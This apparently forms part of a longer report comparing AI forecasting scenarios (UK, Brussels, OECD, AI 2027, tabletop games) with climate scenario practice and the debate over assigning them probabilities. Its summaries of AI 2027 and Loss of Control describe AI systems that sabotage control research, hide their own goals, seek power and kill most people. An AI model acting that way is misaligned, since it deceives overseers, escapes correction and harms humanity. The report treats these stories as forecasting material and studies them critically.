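The four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses, so they are closer to a high-to-low range than to a set of contrasting worlds. Politics, investment and public opinion appear as possible causes of faster or slower progress, but the scenarios do not trace AI's effects on jobs, security or relations between countries. The team partly makes up for this with eight variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", systems become creative and good at planning but still cannot remember what they learn on the job. An employer would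 need to plan quite differently for such a system than for one that is less capable overall.

The OECD says that its scenario set, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio was also one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper, and members of his writing team gave the OECD team input.

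The other sets have similar links. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised both the British and the Brussels teams. The UK report and the OECD paper use the same words to describe what robots can do in their fastest scenarios. Any similarity between the levels of AI progress in the British and OECD sets therefore shouldn't be treated as two independent groups reaching the same view.

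### Numbers that follow the story

Unlike the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, none of the three teams ran its storylines through linked models. The OECD team extrapolated trends in task length, and its indicator scores are hypothetical.

The numbers in the British scenarios are scores from 1 to 5 that summarise the writers' judgement. The scores are not always consistent. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the scenario itself, but 2 in an annex that explains the changes since 2023. The economic assumptions are given in words. In Slow Burn AI spreads as fast as electrification did, in Open Frontier as fast as the internet, and in Augmented Growth as fast as smartphones. One of the few growth figures is in Augmented Growth, where the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, which works out at about 2.9% a year.

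The Brussels staff plotted two measures for each scenario, one of which is the computation used in the year's largest training run. It starts from an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations for 2024 and grows at first by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. Each year, the growth factor then falls to 0.7 of its previous value in Plateau and 0.9 in Take-off. If this decline starts in the second year, computation rises about 4.4-fold in two years in Plateau (2.5 × 1.75) and 11-fold in Take-off (3.5 × 3.15).

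The other measure is the score on RE-Bench, a test that compares AI with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means the result matches a strong reference solution. The staff expected even very good systems to level off below about 1.7. In Take-off, they let the score rise about 0.1 beyond the expected ceiling to indicate that superintelligence had arrived.

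The staff also adjusted the curves by hand to fit events in the stories. Computation grows more slowly after the invasion in Hot War, and faster in the last two years of Loss of Control because AI systems are trying to gain power. CFG calls its RE-Bench figures demonstrative and advises readers to compare the scenarios instead of relying on single values. The curves make the scenarios easier to compare, but readers cannot use them to find mistakes in a storyline because the staff drew them to match it.

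A separate model could test whether a scenario's story works. In the UK set, the economy does badly in Transformation Economy because people who lose their jobs spend less, which almost cancels out the gains from AI. In Take-Off even more people lose their jobs, yet the economy grows rapidly because the rich spend more and firms invest heavily. Either outcome is conceivable, depending on the size of these opposing effects. Economists could estimate the effects with a model and might find that one of the stories does not work, as ecosystem modellers found with the harvests in Adapting Mosaic. GO-Science says further modelling of automation, productivity and growth is under way.

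### Low scenarios that events have overtaken

A government needs a scenario in which AI falls short of expectations, for example to test a budget that assumes AI will raise productivity. Such a scenario is plausible only if AI in 2030 is at least as capable as it is now.

At the UK's lowest capability level for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Four months after the office published this, an AI model autonomously made a breakthrough in theoretical computer science. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its internal models found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially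 with the number of variables, *n*. The new algorithm refutes this, because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than *n*. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on the hypothesis.

In the scenario's defence, its AI already outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a mathematical proof. An AI that finds algorithms may still be unable to make a breakthrough in biology, where someone has to run the experiments. But the description of the lowest level makes no exception for mathematics. It lists AI's strengths as software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and mathematics appears in such a list only at the next level up.

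Slow Burn and Open Frontier also have a timing problem. Both use the lowest level, but AI progress in them slows only after 2028. AI would have to improve for two more years and still be less able to make discoveries than it was in October 2026. An earlier slowdown or a higher level could fix this, but a higher level would also affect the rest of Slow Burn, where job losses are mild because of what AI cannot do.

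AI progress overtook the OECD's lowest scenario even sooner. In Progress Stalls, AI can complete four-hour software tasks in 2030. According to figures from the testing organisation METR that GO-Science cites, the best models were already completing 12-hour tasks about half the time in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Starting from about two hours in October 2025, even Progress Accelerates would have reached only three or four hours by then, so the measurement was above all four scenarios. METR's tests cover well-defined software work, and AI may be much less independent in messier jobs. However, there is similar evidence from mathematics, where Progress Slows has AI capable of researcher-level reasoning by mid-2030 and the 3-SAT result suggests that AI had reached this level by late 2026.

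AI progress could still stall next year, but at a higher level than these scenarios describe. SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the previous climate scenarios, took years to go out of date, while the AI scenarios did so within months. CFG's Plateau may stay current a little longer, because one of its endings includes a disappointing training run in 2027.

Some users had already stopped considering slow progress. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and social care is how the UK deploys and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. But all three scenarios also have high adoption, so they help little in planning for hospitals that buy capable AI and then hardly use it.

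## What do single detailed AI storylines and role-play exercises do differently?

The British, Brussels and OECD teams each wrote several fairly short scenarios. Other forecasters describe a single future in great detail, with dates and figures that readers can later check. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

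Kokotajlo had tried this before in "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay about the next five years of AI that he wrote at a weekend workshop in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of its technical claims held up, according to Nardo (2026) in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. It predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, that models would write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Most of the political and cultural claims failed. AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet did not split into separate versions for different ideologies. Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Nardo quotes him as saying he was "probably just wrong" that AI would shift people's political views.

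OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond but could not speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

### One path and two endings

The story starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In early 2027, AI has almost automated coding, and China steals the company's best model. The AI then does more and more of the research that improves it, and within about a year it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

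The story splits when OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. China is only a few months behind, and a committee of company and government officials has to vote on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI gives its successors its own goals, people hand it more and more of the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and has a few months to test it. Nobody can be sure the new system shares human goals, but it does.

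Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, explains the two endings in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single disastrous ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried for some time to write an ending in which the world gets much longer than a few months to solve the problem, but gave up because they could not make the international politics believable. A less detailed scenario could have avoided this difficulty with a phrase like "governments agree to slow down".

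### How the writers built it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the story away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-play, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

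Writing forward like this is very different from the morphological analysis that the British and Brussels teams used. The writers consider only what could follow from the events they have already chosen, so they examine cause and effect closely but never consider most of the alternatives.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would also make the story too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so this method would never include it. But the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises.

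The writers tried to choose the most likely outcome for the most important questions, such as whether the AI would have its own goals and how far governments would get involved. They made smaller details specific even when they thought them unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

The date was a compromise. When the work began, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of such AI by 2027. By publication, his median and his colleagues' medians were later, but they still considered 2027 about the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median if the forecast includes a long tail of much later dates. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to explain it.

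### The models behind the dates

The team published supplements with forecasts of computing power, the AI's goals, the arrival of superhuman coding ("timelines") and the speed of progress after that ("takeoff"). The story only partly illustrates these forecasts. The team produced the computing figures early and used them almost directly in the story. It listed several hypotheses about the AI's goals and used the one it considered most likely. But it finished the timelines and takeoff models late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the takeoff model affected the spacing of some milestones, but that otherwise the two models mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

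The original timelines model extended METR's measured trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one (invented figures). Even an infinite number of doublings would then take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, after which AI could complete tasks of any length, whatever length it started from. If every doubling took 5 months, AI could complete tasks about 1,000 times longer after 50 months than at the start, which might or might not be enough to replace a programmer.

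Critics objected in 2025 that assumptions like this determined the date more than the data did. The team has since accepted much of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on task lengths has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what length would amount to full automation and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

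They now prefer to start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time until AI can fully automate coding is then:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one assumption at a time, using other values the team mentions.

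| Assumption changed | Months needed | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automation needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |

The definition of full automation matters much less here than it did for task lengths. The most important number is today's uplift. Researchers could in principle measure it, but they have mostly estimated it by asking programmers, who may exaggerate.

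The speed of takeoff depends partly on how well AI chooses experiments, because a company still has to decide which ones to run once AI writes all the code. The team's current model therefore includes a measure of AI's "research taste". Retraining also slows takeoff, because a company has to retrain its AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The team left this delay out of its model until August 2026, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

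The team's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI along the way. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

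Later evidence went against the revision. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI itself has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

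### A single vivid story as a public forecast

Critics also object to publishing a single central story such as *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* calls its story a prediction, not a recommendation, but *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that many people take it as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. The response cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Readers can easily take a story in which China steals the key technology as a reason to develop AI faster, even though doing so leads to disaster in the race ending.

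The team has replied partly by stressing its uncertainty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was "just one of many possible futures", though the one that seemed most likely to the writers. The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The second offer encourages others to describe a wider range of futures, but a reader who opens only *AI 2027* will not see those futures.

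The story in *AI 2027* also leaves out a disagreement among the people who worked on it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines supplement, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. That view appears only in the supplement, though a scenario set could have made it a second storyline.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the think tank RAND, 2026) recommends that independent groups test the core assumptions of influential AI forecasting models and compare the models' predictions with events, as happens in climate modelling. So far the AI Futures Project has done much of this work itself.

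### The claims for 2025 and 2026

The writers were much more confident in their forecast for 2025 and 2026 than in the rest, because for those years they could mostly extend existing trends. The table compares some of their claims with what happened, using the group's gradings from February and August 2026.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
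| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value in October |
| OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
| China's best company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | It was about four months behind on one combined index, which may understate the gap |
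| China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this, and its main companies still competed |

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review from autumn 2025, found events only about a month behind the story. The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was less favorable and put progress on the measurable claims at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

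The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the team averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%. The team also found that it had drawn one of its original graphs incorrectly. Task length grew at 66% of the pace shown on the published curve, but at 104% of the pace the model had predicted.

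By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. They had also found that AI was speeding up software research much less than the scenario predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. Three months later, METR's estimate put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this change must reflect faster progress, but such a large reversal also shows how poorly anyone can measure the quantity that matters most to the forecast. METR would not have been surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

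Data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, seem to point the opposite way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with figures the companies have released about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those the companies observed. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's AI could reliably handle research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, while an extrapolation from benchmarks gave nearly 27 hours.

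Both findings could be true. Benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks, and an AI that reliably handles only short pieces of real work can still speed up a laboratory a great deal if researchers give it thousands of them. METR also studied Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, and Naam notes that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. But the story depends on AI carrying out long projects with little help, and the data from OpenAI and Google count against that.

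The political claims have been less accurate than the technical ones, as they were in the 2021 essay. Nardo points out that nobody can answer questions about Chinese policy or American voters by extending a line on a graph. Even the political claims counted as correct have to be read loosely. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose influence or their jobs inside the leading company in 2027. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in 2026, when the US government cut off Anthropic, a whole company that stresses safety. The two events are similar, but if any similar event counts as a correct prediction, the forecast is no longer very specific.

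Most other forecasters underestimated how fast the technology would progress. Todd (October 2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over 18 months AI researchers, the public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had all expected slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast for most of that period, but relying on it would have prepared a reader better than relying on those groups.

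The team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Several simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

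Other writers accept that AI is speeding up AI research but reject some of the team's conclusions from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. AI might become excellent at that and still lack the data to master law or medicine. The original story depends on AI's research skill carrying over to other fields, since its AI goes from research engineering to every kind of mental work within a year.

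### What detail reveals and what one path hides

*AI 2027* is much easier to check than the scenario sets because its claims are dated. If AI progress stalls, the British office can say that one of its five scenarios covered this. Kokotajlo's team had to publish a list of errors within a year. It now forecasts by comparing the story with actual events and adjusting its dates according to how far events are ahead or behind. The climate community took far longer to replace coal assumptions that researchers had already challenged.

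Detail can also expose weaknesses in a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. As an invented example, a proposal might say that companies should pause when their AI becomes dangerous. A writer then has to decide who notices the danger, whether that person has the authority to stop the work, and what rival companies do the next day. A gap in the story may only mean that the writer lacks imagination, but it shows what the policy's supporters still have to explain.

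But one path, even with two endings, shows little of the range of possible futures. In the story, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything in about a year. The writers thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. Governments could pass laws and negotiate a treaty in five years but hardly in ten weeks, yet both endings use nearly the same pace. Both also include the theft, the close race with China and the AI's hidden goals. Neither would help a finance ministry plan for the possibility that AI disappoints.

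### Letting players decide what happens next

Role-play can recover some of this range, because different players make different choices from the same starting point. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. Past players include journalists, US congressional staff, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

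The organisers set the opening situation. It is April 2027 in their story, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen it and is running its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because they consider it the last point at which the story is close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may consider extreme measures, and the players decide how governments and companies react.

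Most games end with the development of superintelligence. In some, governments fail to react and the leading company gains power over them. The AI only sometimes follows human intentions. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The organisers say the exercise has helped them and many players think about how events might unfold.

These results are more useful for ideas than as evidence of what is likely. The organisers give no counts for most outcomes, and a game that opens with a theft and a race will produce cyberattacks. The players are also not the presidents and generals who would make the decisions. The games are not an independent check on *AI 2027* either, since early games helped shape the story and the story now supplies their starting point. A group that wanted a wider range could begin some games with a large American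 lead, no theft, or AI that has stopped improving.

### Futures to aim for

Writers can also use a detailed story to describe a future they would like. In 2025, Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, a pair of detailed futures set in 2035. In one, people keep AI as a controllable tool, and in the other, many independent groups develop technologies that favour defence and spread power widely. The institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. The Nature Futures Framework also starts with a desirable future.

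The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the "least bad plan we currently know of". The group had planned the scenario as a test of its advice to the US government. Writing it forced the group to scrutinize its own proposals the way it recommends scrutinizing everyone else's.

To get an outside check on its two futures, Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts. Together they turned key milestones into forecasting questions and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments. If forecasters give one milestone a very low probability, the writers learn which part of their hopeful story others find hardest to believe. But the writers can't tell from separate forecasts whether reaching one milestone would make the next more likely, and a route to 2035 depends on those connections.

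## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

The AI Futures Project attaches odds and median dates to its forecasts, while the newest climate scenarios and the British government's AI scenarios have neither. Climate researchers have argued over whether to give scenarios probabilities since the IPCC published SRES in 2000. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues, 2004), SRES held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of its 40 scenarios and that the full range best expressed the uncertainty.

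### The argument over SRES

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted experts to assign probabilities to scenarios. He argued that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless without telling them how likely this is. He and others also warned that if experts gave no probabilities, scenario users would make up their own, perhaps to suit their politics.

When scenarios came without probabilities, users made their own assumptions, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*. Some treated the highest and lowest scenarios as the limits of what could happen, some picked out a few scenarios, and others assumed that all were equally likely. Equal weights are not neutral, because they give more probability to the kinds of scenario that the writers included more often. If one of four scenarios has high emissions,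 equal weights give high emissions a 25% chance. Adding a second high scenario raises this to 40%, even though high emissions have not become more likely.

Grübler and Nakićenović, two of the scientists behind SRES, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Researchers can't estimate the probability of an emissions scenario the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, from the records of millions of houses. There is only one twenty-first century, and its emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made.

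A probability for an emissions scenario can therefore only be a degree of belief, but it can still be useful. The IPCC's 2001 assessment called subjective judgements of likelihood unavoidable for many important climate events, especially dangerous ones. The IPCC's SRES, however, said that the uncertainty from whatever was left out of it through ignorance cannot be quantified, even in principle.

Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to CO₂, which researchers can estimate by comparing models with temperature records since 1856. The past is a weaker guide to technology and politics, because the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

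Forecasts can also change what people do, a problem that Dessai and Hulme consider largely intractable in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004). They conclude that it is still unclear whether probabilities help, and suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. Hausfather's warming ranges for the 2026 climate set take this form, because each applies only if emissions follow a given scenario and does not include the probability that they will.

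### A single path or a region of similar futures

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that people can attach probabilities to "cones or regions" but not to lines. The chance that emissions will follow one exact curve until 2100 is practically zero, and so is the chance that a story will come true in every detail. But there may well be a substantial chance that emissions in 2100 will be between 30 and 60 billion tonnes. For the probabilities of such regions to add up to 100%, the regions must cover every possible outcome without overlapping.

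Scenario writers rarely divide the future this way. GO-Science leaves likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 AI scenarios and stresses that they are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could begin as one scenario and turn into another. Giving one of them, Slow Burn, a 20% chance would therefore have no clear meaning.

The three levels of AI capability in the British set come closer to what a forecaster needs. In 2030, AI either outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster could give odds for these levels after closing the gaps between them, for example by deciding where to put an AI that outperforms experts at two-thirds of tasks.

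The office does judge the likelihood of some outcomes. For instance, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. It also finds rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures", but this partly reflects which futures the writers chose to include.

### How detail changes the odds

Suppose a story has five steps: AI automates coding, a rival country steals the AI, the developer speeds up in response, the AI acquires goals of its own, and nobody notices in time. If each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that exactly one step fails is higher, at about 41%. With ten such steps, the chance of the whole story falls to about 11%.

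The steps of a good story are rarely independent, since each helps cause the next. If the five steps always happened together or not at all, the story would be 80% likely. But if each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, that figure already includes the dependence, and the story is again 33% likely.

The same logic limits how likely *AI 2027* can be. The full story must be less likely than one part of it, the AI's particular goals, to which Lifland gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. A detailed story can still be more likely than any other story with the same level of detail.

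Adding detail to a story makes it less likely but can make it seem more likely. Morgan attributes this to *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. He adds that a vivid story makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Readers of the five-step story could therefore overestimate how likely that story is and underestimate the chance of losing control of AI, which could also happen without a theft.

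Morgan, who has studied energy forecasts with David Keith, concludes that detailed storylines without probabilities often make people overconfident about the range of possible futures. Past forecasts support only part of this conclusion. The US Energy Information Administration kept predicting an earlier date for China to overtake the United States in energy use, and China still did so sooner than projected. Official forecasters were clearly too confident, but they had published single figures, not storylines, so their error doesn't show that storylines make overconfidence worse.

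### Odds from experts and models

When people directly estimate the probabilities of several ranges, one at a time, their answers often add up to more than 100%. They also tend to give the ranges similar probabilities, so the number of ranges affects the result. Ho and colleagues instead asked experts to compare the ranges in pairs and judge how much more likely one was than the other. For example, if there are only three ranges, and an expert considers A twice as likely as B and B three times as likely as C, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Six ranges give 15 pairs, which is more than the calculation needs, so the researchers could check whether each expert's answers were consistent.

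In the first of three studies, 44 people at a 2016 workshop in Venice estimated emissions in 2100, assuming climate policy was mild at best. The researchers dropped six participants whose answers were too inconsistent. The others disagreed widely but clearly did not consider all ranges of emissions equally likely. The median of their individual medians was about 54 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year.

Ten years later, that figure looks high. Emissions are now around 40 billion tonnes a year, and Van Vuuren and colleagues expected the highest scenario in the 2026 set to reach roughly 53 billion tonnes in 2100, about a third more than today. A typical expert's middle estimate from 2016 is therefore close to what the designers now consider the highest plausible level. The experts' views were also not independent of the existing scenarios. Many had worked on modelling the SSPs, and every page of the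 questionnaire showed the SSPs' emissions.

Modellers can also calculate odds for future emissions. They choose a probability distribution for each input, such as population growth or the cost of solar power, and run a model thousands of times with values drawn from these distributions. The spread of the results gives the odds. Van Vuuren and Riahi contrast this with the storyline method, in which writers first decide how the major uncertainties turn out and then choose values for everything else that fit the story.

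The calculated probabilities depend heavily on how the inputs are correlated. As an invented example, suppose that the yearly growth of income per person and the yearly fall in CO₂ per dollar are each uncertain by 0.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). If they are independent, the growth of emissions per person is uncertain by √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 points. If economies that grow faster also become cleaner faster, with a correlation of 0.6, the uncertainty falls to about 0.45 points. After 75 years, a one-standard-deviation increase would put emissions per person about 40% above the central estimate, compared with about 70% if the inputs were independent. Modellers have to choose the correlation, and past data may not be a reliable basis for that choice.

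Van Vuuren and colleagues cite several recent projections of this kind, including a 2022 one by Rennert and colleagues. They find these projections valuable but give no probabilities for their own scenarios, because the projections involve methods and subjective judgements that are not widely shared among researchers. They leave likelihood to later research. They do expect scenarios at the edges of the range to be less likely than those in the middle, since emissions can only be "as high as plausible" if at least one assumption is close to its limit.

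Investors often want scenarios to come with probabilities. According to research described by the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, scenarios without them are of limited use for decisions that weigh risk against return. The researchers started from 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. They applied two methods and found a median warming of around 2.7°C by 2100. The methods gave consistent results, but this is only modest support because both used the same estimates.

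### Odds on AI futures

AI forecasters state odds more freely than climate scientists do, but they have less to check those odds against. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which AI experts debated with *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records on other kinds of questions. The experts gave much higher odds that AI would cause human extinction. The two groups had not converged after months of debate, even though they were rewarded for persuading each other.

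In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), Katzke (2024) recommends planning for several scenarios alongside making forecasts, because advanced AI is hard to forecast. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but nothing in the past closely resembles the arrival of advanced AI. Even on nearer-term questions, forecasters on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 AI tournament, although an analysis of other AI questions found that they did better.

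The probabilities people give also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the difference is that automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain all 69 years. Changing how a question was framed could shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, but a probability for "rapid progress" would still depend on wording unless the question specified which tasks AI must do, how reliably and by when. The OECD's interviewees gave less precise answers, mostly leaning towards its two middle scenarios.

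Forecasts can also help writers choose scenarios. Katzke describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that began with 14 factors and 47 possible values for them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. The team surveyed experts about each factor and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that captured clusters in their forecasts. This makes the list manageable, but the scenarios are only as good as the forecasts. The method is likely to leave out futures that few experts expect, even though a scenario set may be most useful for those.

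### Planning without agreed odds

Not every plan needs odds. If it works in all the scenarios, nobody has to know which one is most likely. Morgan therefore recommends starting from the decision and working backwards:

1. Would a different prediction change the decision? If not, there is no need to predict.
2. If it would, can anyone make a sufficiently precise prediction? If so, improve it and use it.
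3. If not, look for a *robust* plan, which does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, or one that can proceed in stages.

Lempert and colleagues describe how to use a computer to search for robust plans. Analysts generate many scenarios, test a plan in each, and separate the scenarios where it does well from those where it does badly. They then look for what the bad scenarios have in common and for a cheap way to guard against it. Finally, they calculate how likely the remaining bad scenarios would have to be for a different plan to be better.

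Suppose a government can spend £1 billion now on retraining centres that will save £8 billion if AI replaces workers rapidly, and nothing otherwise. The expected savings exceed the cost if the chance of rapid replacement is above 12.5%. If one adviser puts the chance at 20% and another at 60%, the minister can go ahead without settling their disagreement. If the estimates were 5% and 20%, the disagreement would matter, because only the second is high enough to justify the spending.

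Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this approach still requires judgement. Analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the plans to test, so they can miss a weakness that appears only in a future outside that range.

Robust plans often leave room to change course. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), from the later climate debate, recommends early steps that keep several options open so that planners can adjust to higher or lower emissions.

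In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments planning for AI to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to build plans around a single date. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. Language models drafted the report under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised the text.

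The RAND team wants governments to link these plans to *triggers*, observable developments that prompt planners to reconsider their assumptions. Two examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either appeared, planners would need to review any plan that assumes slow progress.

The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, even if no company has released it. Help for displaced workers can be tied to changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to prepare it in advance because new benefit systems take years to set up. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

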